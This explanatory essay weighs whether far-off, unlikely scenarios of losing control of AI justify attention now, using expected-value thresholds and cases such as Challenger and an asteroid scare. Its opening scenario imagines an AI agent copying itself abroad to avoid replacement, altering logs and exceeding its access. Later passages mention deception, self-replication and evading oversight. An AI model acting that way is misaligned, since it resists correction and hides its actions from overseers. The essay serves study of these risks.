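# Whether far-future, unlikely scenarios of losing control of AI justify attention now

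## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Besides answering questions, artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly write and run software, use online accounts and carry out long tasks with little supervision. As people hand over more of this work, it becomes more important that they can step in when something goes wrong. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter greatly. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted as early as 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, gave a similar warning less than a decade later.

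People often object that scenarios of losing control of AI are too distant, too unlikely or too hypothetical to deserve attention now. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what exactly they mean and how much attention the other side has in mind, but both sides often leave these points vague.

### Loss of control, and one scenario of it

A scenario describes how events could unfold, without claiming that they will. Suppose a cloud-computing company puts its data centres under the control of an AI agent, a system that plans and acts through software without step-by-step instructions. In training, the agent earned high scores for keeping customers' computing jobs running. The company then schedules a replacement. The agent, which has access to the company's calendar and can rent servers, copies itself to machines abroad before the switch and alters the logs. Engineers discover the copies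 three weeks later. By then, hospitals and payment firms depend on services that the copies run, and nobody can shut down all the copies without cutting off those customers.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sets out three conditions for such a scenario. The system must have sufficient capabilities (here, copying itself and hiding the fact), it must have a propensity to use them against its operators' intentions, and people must have deployed it somewhere with the access to do harm. Someone who calls the scenario unlikely may doubt any one of these conditions.

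Each detail in the data-centre story makes it less probable, so this particular chain of events is very unlikely. But loss of control could come about in many other ways, so its overall probability can't be judged from this one story. In some of these other scenarios, no AI system resists anyone. For example, managers might let AI systems decide on loans, purchases and hiring because their competitors do and because the systems are usually right, until no one understands the decisions well enough to overrule them. Researchers call this passive loss of control, and they call the kind in the data-centre story active. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both, while Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active kind.

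Definitions differ in other ways too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed meaning. For Bengio and colleagues, control is lost only when regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has no such condition: it refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. That gives them three degrees:

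- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The harm in the data-centre story would probably be limited. Only the strict degree of loss of control is clearly an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

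Much of the argument about whether loss of control is remote depends on how the term is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it to AI far less capable than a superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability). According to the paper, the potential for this has existed for a long time. If the term is reserved for extinction, however, there are no cases on record. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that even a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. A definition that requires the system's actions to have major consequences excludes the chatbot without requiring the loss to be permanent.

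### Three claims in one label

Someone who calls a scenario "far-future and unlikely" may be making up to three claims: that it is far off, that it has a low probability, and that it is imagined, meaning nobody has observed it or anything much like it.

An event can be far off, unlikely or unprecedented without being the other two. Halley's Comet will return in 2061, which is decades away but close to certain. A given lottery ticket could win on Saturday, but almost certainly won't. In early July 1945 nobody had ever seen a nuclear explosion, yet the physicists preparing the first test in New Mexico had good reason to expect one within weeks. Geologists have found the crater of the asteroid that struck at the end of the dinosaurs' era, so an impact on that scale has happened before, but the chance of another in any one year is minute.

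The expected date mostly affects when to start work, and the probability mostly affects how much the work is worth. A lack of observations is a different kind of problem, because it weakens every estimate, including the reassuring ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence. This grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and the paper states that it is not a probability. Many of the studies used artificial settings, so their results may not carry over to real use. For the most dangerous properties, better evidence may never be available, because responsible researchers cannot stage a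 fully realistic test. The lack of a convincing observation is therefore poor evidence that loss of control is improbable, though it is also no evidence that it is probable.

"Unlikely" also means little without a time period. Suppose a disaster has a constant 0.5 percent chance of happening each year. It is very unlikely in any given year, but the chance that it happens at least once in fifty years is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 percent.

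### What "near-term" and "long-term" bundle together

Researchers on the effects of AI have long sorted themselves into "near-term" and "long-term" camps. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how people in the field used the two words and found four separate dimensions underneath:

- capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
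- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further ahead;
- certainty: whether to stay with well-understood issues or take on speculative ones;
- extremity: whether to study effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum. Capabilities and impacts both have to do with time, but a near-term capability can have a long-term impact. An algorithm already in use, for example, could entrench an injustice for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that a two-way split between near-term and long-term leads researchers to neglect such cases. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why people choose their problems. Andrew Ng, for example, appealed to certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

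The phrase "far-future and unlikely" leaves out one of these four, extremity. Two people can agree on the date and the odds of a scenario and still disagree about whether it deserves attention, because only one of them gives much weight to how bad it would be.

An exchange from 2016 shows the effect of this confusion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was to work on at the time, which a survey about dates could not have settled.

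### Timelines and expected value

A timeline is a probability distribution over when AI of a stated capability will arrive. It assigns more probability to likelier dates instead of picking a single one. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, collected such distributions in May and June 2016 from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave a 10 percent chance of this happening within nine years (by 2025) and a 50 percent chance within 45 years (by 2061). "Decades away" is a fair description of the midpoint, but it leaves out the 10 percent chance they gave to the first nine years.

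Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that does $500,000 of damage, the expected loss from flooding is $500 a year. A guaranteed annual bill of $500 has the same expected value, but few owners would consider the two equivalent, which is one reason people buy insurance.

"Distant" and "unlikely" can enter a calculation as separate numbers, with the size of the loss as a third. Grace and colleagues also asked how things would go for humanity in the long run if such machines arrived, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Multiplying this by the 10 percent chance of arrival by 2025 gives a 0.5 percent chance that the machines would arrive by then and turn out extremely badly. For arrival by 2061, the result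 is 2.5 percent. These figures are rough because they combine an average with a median, and because an extremely bad outcome could have causes other than loss of control. People disagree about whether to act on such calculations when the probabilities are far smaller than these.

### Four kinds of attention

"Attention" can mean anything from a research grant to a ban. It helps to separate four kinds, in rising order of cost.

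Study is the form of attention that takes the fewest resources. It means finding out what could happen and how one would know, for instance by measuring how often and why AI systems use abilities that undermine control. The Singapore Consensus treats such measurement as part of assessing the risk. Study mostly takes researchers' time, and some of the results are useful even if the scenario never occurs. For example, Uuk and colleagues note that tests of persuasion and self-replication are also relevant to deliberate misuse by people.

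Monitoring means watching for signs that the scenario is starting. *Signals in the Noise*, for example, is about detecting loss of control from open sources, and describes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Monitoring requires permanent staff and produces false alarms. Stix and colleagues worry that, without a clear definition of loss of control, officials will raise alarms over events that fall well short of it and make people sceptical about the real thing.

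Preparation goes further, because it changes how people build and run things before anything has happened. It includes emergency plans and limits on what an AI system may do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the difference between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. A response plan can restore control in the first kind of case, but only measures taken beforehand can help with the second.

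Restricting development means slowing or stopping work on more capable systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that taking an extra year or two to make models safer before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Restriction also means losing whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime, which Amodei acknowledges. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes him on his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

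A scenario may justify one of these but not the next. The owner of the house on the flood plain, facing an expected loss of $500 a year, should certainly read the flood map and might keep some sandbags, but abandoning the house would be absurd. Similarly, someone can consistently think loss of control is improbable this decade, support research on it and oppose any pause in development. The 2016 survey suggests that many researchers held something like this view. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and only 12 percent wanted less, when the average forecast put the decisive technology decades away. Uuk and colleagues took a similar position in 2026. They recommended sustained investment in the capacity to evaluate AI systems, and advised regulators against both dismissing the risk and diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence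 behind them.

### How the label has aged

When Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), some people worried about superintelligent AI, while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. Around 2015, AI researchers commonly called the problem far-future. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70 percent agreed that Stuart Russell's argument about the risks of highly advanced AI pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent rated work on it at that time as less valuable than work on the field's other problems. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in the Stanford University panel report *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" (quoted in the slide deck *100 year study on AI*, 2016). A White House report that October concluded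 that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" (quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, 2016). By 2023 the far-future label was openly disputed, and more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, recalls that such worries peaked in 2023 and 2024, in a tone so sensational that a backlash was inevitable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found experts split between those who considered loss of control implausible and those who thought it likely enough to merit attention. On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic,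 OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Amodei put one of the dangers only six to twelve months away. By then, many people in the industry no longer considered the problem far-future, though experts as a whole had not agreed on the date or the odds.

### Four positions

Some people hold that the stakes are so high that even a small probability of losing control justifies attention. Others argue that safeguards take years to develop, so work on them has to start well before anyone can be sure of needing them. Critics answer that speculation about such futures is too poorly grounded to guide action and draws attention away from the harms that AI systems already do. Some people reject the label "far-future, unlikely" because they think the scenario describes processes already under way.

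## The case that high stakes justify attention at low probability

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough. He treats this as an ordinary rule of risk management. He thinks that airlines and hospitals already follow it, but that even well-qualified people forget it when they discuss AI.

### Price's argument

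His argument has five steps:

1. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. An existential catastrophe caused by AI would be about as disastrous as anything could be, so its probability would have to be extremely low.
3. Many leading AI scientists warn that the risk is real, and the probabilities people give for it are not tiny.
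4. Those who dismiss the risk have not shown that its probability is low enough to ignore.
5. So influential people and institutions should not dismiss it.

Price says he takes no side on whether the warnings are correct. He asks only that people who want to set the risk aside first estimate how likely they are to be wrong, and consider whether that chance is low enough for a risk this large.

Step 4 puts the burden of proof on the people who dismiss the risk, which can look unfair. Price defends it by citing another philosopher, Heather Douglas, who argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007) that two decisions with the same chance of error can call for different standards because the errors have different consequences. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it almost never sends home someone having a heart attack, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people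 go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Douglas thinks scientists face the same choice. In a 1978 study, researchers exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and made slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Wrongly marking too many slides as healthy would lead to weak regulation, while wrongly marking too many as cancerous would lead to needless regulation. So whoever judges the doubtful slides has to consider which mistake is worse.

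Comparing the harm from each possible mistake doesn't always favour the person giving the warning, however. Studying loss of control would waste some researchers' time if it turned out to be impossible, but banning a technology for the same mistaken reason could forfeit a great deal of wealth and many lives that the technology would have saved. By Douglas's reasoning, a study should require little evidence and a ban much more. Price asks only that people take the risk seriously, so his conclusion requires little evidence.

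Price suggests commercial aviation as a guide to how low the bar should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The figure is hard to apply because it is a rate per flight, and nobody has settled whether the equivalent unit for AI is a year, a model or the whole technology. It is also a standard for which risks to run. Whether to spend money investigating a risk is a separate question that depends on how much the investigation would cost.

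Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI catastrophe. He replies that decision-makers often have only experts' rough judgments, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The second is Pascal's mugging, the worry that people would have to act on any story, however improbable, if the outcome it described were terrible enough. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, though the respondents to the 2021 survey he cites already worked on the long-term risks of AI.

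### The Challenger launch

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rockets' supplier, Thiokol, had warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

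*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, compares NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. With seven people on board, the engineers' figure means about one expected death for every 14 launches, and the managers' figure means about one for every 14,000. If the engineers were right, waiting for a warmer day to launch Challenger would have been a small sacrifice compared with the risk to the crew.

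Feynman thought the managers were confident partly because earlier flights had come back safely, which he compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. On one of those flights, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

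The engineers were too optimistic as well. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) cite a NASA estimate, made with hindsight, that put the risk of the first shuttle flight at 1 in 12. They calculate that just before Challenger's last flight the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. The difference came from dangers that people did not know about or had underrated. Nuclear power has a similar record. Three accidents melted reactor cores in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation, which is four times the rate that the first full risk study had predicted.

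These cases support Price's suspicion of confident reassurance about new and complex technology. They are weaker evidence of how often warnings are right, since Challenger is famous because the engineers' warning came true. Price also acknowledges that Boisjoly's team predicted the failure of a system they had designed, whereas AI scientists were divided and were worrying about machines that did not yet exist.

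### The dispute with *Nature*

Price was responding to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The journal's editors described warnings of existential risk as "fearmongering narratives" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

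*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an earlier version of Price's paper, called this dismissal "inappropriate and irresponsible" and urged *Nature* to reconsider. In October 2023, *Nature* printed Price and Connelly's letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. Price objects that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out a risk that some of the field's leading scientists took seriously, and certainly not with the confidence that the stakes required.

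This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a risk can be ignored because it is hypothetical. It doesn't fully address the editors' objection, because they also thought that talking about doomsday does damage. If they are right, attention does harm beyond taking up researchers' time, and that harm raises how probable a disaster has to be before the attention is worthwhile.

### Calculating the threshold

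Price's rule doesn't give the bar for any particular measure, but expected value offers a way to calculate it. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster over some period and *L* the loss if it happens. A precaution costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the probability falls to *p* × (1 − *e*), so the expected loss plus the cost of the precaution is *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. The precaution is worth its cost if this total is less than *p* × *L*, which is the case whenever *C* is less than *p* × *e* × *L*. The threshold probability is therefore:

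*p\** = *C* / (*e* × *L*)

A $10 billion research programme that would remove 1 percent of the risk of human extinction would be worth its cost if that risk were at least 1 in 8,000. This assumes 8 billion lives valued at $1 million each, a low figure by the standards of safety regulation in rich countries. A 1 in 8,000 chance of 8 billion deaths is one million expected deaths, and the programme would prevent 1 percent of them, or 10,000, worth $10 billion.

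The 2016 survey implied a roughly 2.5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is 200 times the threshold. People dispute such estimates, but the programme would still pass even if this one were far too high.

The threshold changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Case | Cost | Share of risk removed | Loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme above | $10 billion | 1% | $8,000 trillion | 1 in 8,000 |
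| Smaller programme | $100 million | 1% | $8,000 trillion | 1 in 800,000 |
| Each life valued at $10 million | $10 billion | 1% | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 80,000 |
| Less effective programme | $10 billion | 0.01% | $8,000 trillion | 1 in 80 |
| Disaster that kills 10 million people | $10 billion | 1% | $10 trillion | 1 in 10 |
| Costly restriction | $10 trillion | 1% | $8,000 trillion | 1 in 8 |
| Costly restriction that works better | $10 trillion | 10% | $8,000 trillion | 1 in 80 |
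| Extremely costly restriction | $100 trillion | 1% | $8,000 trillion | none |

The probability needed to justify a measure rises in proportion to its cost, so a restriction that costs a thousand times as much as the research programme and works no better needs a probability a thousand times as high. At a cost of $100 trillion, the required probability is greater than 1, so the restriction would not be worth its cost even if extinction were certain without it. A probability that easily justifies study or monitoring may therefore fall far short of justifying a halt to development. In late 2025 the European Commission chose one of the cheaper measures, hiring outside specialists to help its officials spot signs of AI models evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

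The low thresholds also depend on the loss being close to total. For a disaster that killed 10 million people, the threshold for the same $10 billion programme would be a probability of 1 in 10. The probability of a milder loss of control therefore can't show that the risk exceeds a threshold set for extinction.

Passing the threshold shows only that a precaution is better than doing nothing. The same $10 billion might do more good elsewhere.

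### Counting only people alive today

A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die worldwide in a typical year. This calculation leaves out future generations. Writers on existential risk often also count the people who would never be born if humanity died out, but many readers find that unconvincing.

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2025 that the stakes are very high "even if you only care about current humans". She expected most of the world to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner is not worth even a 1 percent risk of destroying civilisation. She also thought keeping the risk that low would take great caution, because it is so uncertain what models can do. She recalled that many of her colleagues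 at OpenAI, if asked the right questions, would put the chance that their work would lead to everyone's death at 10 or 20 percent, but that the number "wasn't really connecting" for them.

But slowing AI down can also lead to deaths, so counting only people alive today doesn't settle whether to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay meant 6 million deaths that better medicine would have prevented. To save as many lives as were lost, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 6 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. If the chance was originally 1 percent, the delay would have to remove 7.5 percent of it. A year of good safety work might achieve that, but someone who favours the delay has to argue that it would.

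### An asteroid with a 3 percent chance of impact

Astronomers already have procedures for disasters that probably won't happen. On 27 December 2024 a telescope station in Chile reported a new asteroid, 2024 YR4, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent* (2025) recounts. It was somewhere between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to do local damage. By late January it had about a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Of more than 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids, only this one had a chance above 1 in 1,000, according to Kate Howells (2025), in *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*

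A chance of impact above 1 percent requires a formal warning, so NASA and its partners notified other US agencies, the United Nations and an international group that plans space missions. Observatories kept tracking the asteroid, 2024 YR4, and astronomers arranged for the James Webb Space Telescope to measure its size. Sky at Night Magazine reported that the planning group could start considering a spacecraft mission if the probability stayed above 1 percent. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records an estimate of 2.3 percent, then 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5 percent the next day and to 0.004 percent within a week.

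Astronomers had said the estimate might well rise before it collapsed (WTTW News, 2025). Early observations leave a wide range of possible positions for the asteroid on the day of the possible impact, and Earth takes up a small part of that range. Further observations shrink the range, so as long as Earth is still inside it, Earth takes up a larger part and the probability rises. Once Earth falls outside the range, the probability drops to almost nothing.

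No total cost for this response seems to have been published, but most of it was staff time and time on existing telescopes, and nobody built a spacecraft. The response stayed cheap while more observations could still resolve the question, and a more expensive one would have required the probability to stay high.

Uncertainty about losing control of AI may never be resolved the way uncertainty about an asteroid's path is. Orbits follow known physical laws, so astronomers can calculate an asteroid's possible paths and know that further observations will narrow them. No comparable calculation exists for losing control of AI, and years of study could leave experts as divided as before. There is also no agreed probability, like the 1 percent used for asteroids, at which governments have to act. The probability itself depends partly on the decisions of people who are building AI and profiting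 from it.

### Whether the precaution works

The least well-supported input to the threshold is *e*, the share of the risk that a precaution removes. High stakes justify looking for a precaution that works, but they are not evidence that one exists. If the $10 billion programme removed less than one part in 800,000 of the risk, it would not be worth its cost even if extinction were certain without it.

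The shuttle's history shows how hard it can be to predict *e*, even for hardware that engineers can inspect. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Teri Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. After the Challenger accident revealed one of them, a redesign cut the total risk by about 40 percent, as Benjamin and colleagues report. Later NASA changed how it applied foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a directive against Freon. More debris then struck the shuttle during launch, and the risk rose by about 80 percent. NASA made its largest improvements after fatal accidents showed what to fix, but nobody could learn from human extinction in that way.

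Restrictions on AI could also backfire. Barnes suggested that if companies paused early and nothing bad happened, people would lose patience with pausing. Computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime, and development could then speed through the most dangerous stage, when a pause would have been most useful. She did not think this account was entirely right, but she generally preferred rules that require particular safeguards once models reach a given level of ability.

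A precaution can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. One with a 10 percent chance of removing a tenth of the risk, and no effect otherwise, removes 1 percent of the risk on average, the same as the research programme in the example. But with a loss of $8,000 trillion, almost any positive guess for *e* will make a cheap programme look worthwhile. The same reasoning could support both paying to slow all AI companies down and paying to help the most careful one get ahead, though each might undo the other. Supporters of a precaution therefore need evidence about how it would reduce the risk, such as a test in which it stopped a model from doing something its operators had forbidden.

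Research reduces the risk only by changing what people do. If a study has a 5 percent chance of changing a later decision, and the new decision would remove a fifth of the risk, the study removes 1 percent of the risk on average. A study can also show, before anyone pays for an expensive restriction, that the restriction would not work.

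## The case that preparation has to start early

In the threshold calculation, a precaution works as soon as someone pays for it. But most precautions take years to develop, and a way of keeping AI under control is no use if it is ready only after people have lost control. If the lead time (the time between starting work on a precaution and its becoming effective) is long, people may have to start while the danger still looks distant.

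### The date of the danger and the lead time

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that when to start worrying about a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, Russell expects that the world would begin an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could tell in advance how long the work would take.

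The latest safe starting date is the date of the danger minus the time needed to prepare. If an asteroid is due to hit Earth in 2069 and it takes 30 years to build something that can deflect it, work can begin as late as 2039. If it takes 60 years, work should have begun in 2009.

Russell was answering Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's comparison is persuasive partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. Russell thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

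Preparing for an asteroid is easier than preparing for AI, though, because engineers know roughly how to push an asteroid off course. In 2019 nobody knew how a dangerous AI system would work. Starting early helps only if the work brings a solution closer, and years spent studying the wrong kind of system might not.

### When nobody knows the date

If the date is unknown, the calculation needs probabilities for a range of dates instead of a single year. The philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) for transformative AI, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. He puts the chance of arrival at 10 percent within three years and about 20 percent within five, with a 10 percent chance that it takes more than a century.

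Transformative AI could arrive without anyone losing control of it. But if a precaution has to be in place by then, Ord's figures imply how likely it is to be late when work starts in 2026:

| Lead time | Ready in | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2029 | 10% |
| 5 years | 2031 | about 20% |
| 12 years | 2038 | 50% |
| 100 years | 2126 | 90% |

Waiting has the same effect as a longer lead time. If people wait until 2033 to start on a precaution that takes five years to prepare, it will be ready in 2038, and its chance of being late will rise from about 20 percent to 50 percent.

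A precaution that is late half the time removes half as much risk on average, so its threshold probability doubles. If the $10 billion research programme in the earlier example took 12 years to have an effect, the risk would have to be at least 1 in 4,000 to justify it, instead of 1 in 8,000. This assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If an early arrival is more dangerous because people will have prepared less, the threshold more than doubles. Even so, a large chance of being late seldom rules out a cheap precaution.

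Ord reasons similarly about writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He used to believe there was no time left for another one, but on his timeline the chance that a book would come too late is 1 in 5, which leaves 80 percent of its expected value. He recommends that governments and academics do more to guard against advanced AI arriving early, when people would be least prepared, but he suspects that specialists in AI risk neglect projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field.

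The width of the interval doesn't justify picking a convenient date from it. Ord compares someone who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts say it might not. Other forecasters would put different numbers in the table, and many have changed their own over the past decade.

### Waiting for a clear sign

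Ord thinks this wide range of dates probably won't narrow until the events are upon us, which is a reason not to wait for it to narrow before preparing. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more elaborate argument against waiting to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. He argued that there is no fire alarm for AGI, meaning that no later event will make it clear to everyone that it is time to begin. People who say it is too early to prepare assume that such an event will come.

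Yudkowsky started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported it. If people in groups of three had been just as willing to speak up, at least one person would have reported the smoke in about 98 percent of groups, but someone did so in only three groups out of eight. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10 percent reported it. He thought people were less afraid of the fire than of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

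Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that signs of AGI will always be open to dispute, even among the people closest to the work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran the first one. The cases illustrate Yudkowsky's point that a technology can seem as remote to an expert two years before it arrives as it does fifty years before. They are hand-picked, though, and many people who predicted that a technology was fifty years away have been right. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

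Katja Grace (2021), who led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious than they should be, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. Even fire alarms don't reliably work. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room while a fire alarm rang. Societies have also dealt with other risks without an alarm. A few worried researchers investigated the threat to the ozone layer, the United States National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis in 1976, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Grace expects concern about AI to grow in the same way, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly.

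She also points out that people build fire alarms and decide, long before any fire, that everyone must leave when they ring. People can write such a rule without looking frightened, because nothing is burning yet. The 1 percent rule for asteroids is an alarm of this kind, and governments or companies could commit to similar rules for AI.

A reader commenting on Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, objected that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a disaster without a mechanism like a fire alarm. He gave Covid-19, Chernobyl and the Challenger launch as counterexamples.

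Events since then partly fit both accounts. Concern grew in stages from the 2016 survey to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, as Grace's account predicts, but experts still had not agreed on a date or odds, as Yudkowsky had expected. Both accounts count against waiting for a sign that nobody has specified. Someone who advises waiting should be able to name the sign and explain why it would leave enough time to prepare.

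### Which work to do first

Even if some work has to start early, other work may be better left until later. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) lists one reason to wait and four reasons to start early.

Nearsightedness is the consideration that favours waiting. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safer, and who might then find that she could have chosen better by waiting. AI may turn out not to be the biggest risk, a different part of the problem may matter more, regulation may be more useful, or mainstream researchers may have been going to do the same work anyway.

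If a research community is heading in the wrong direction, the sooner it is corrected, the less effort is wasted. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation more efficient, also brings benefits for longer if it is done early.

Growth means using effort now to have more of it later. Ord estimates that money in a bank or the stock market would buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Persuading other people to join can yield far more labour, and he thinks one early hour spent on this could well produce a hundred later hours. But he warns that a movement that grows too fast may collapse or lose its original values.

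The last consideration is serial depth. Some research has to proceed in order, however many people are available, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth. This consideration comes closest to Russell's argument, and Ord is least certain of it. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

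Ord considers it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thinks it equally plausible that work on growth or on setting a better course could be ten times as valuable. These rough judgments suggest that some kinds of early work are worth much more than others. He makes an exception for specific research that has to happen early to find out whether the risk is credible, to earn academic respect for the subject, or to give a new movement something concrete to show.

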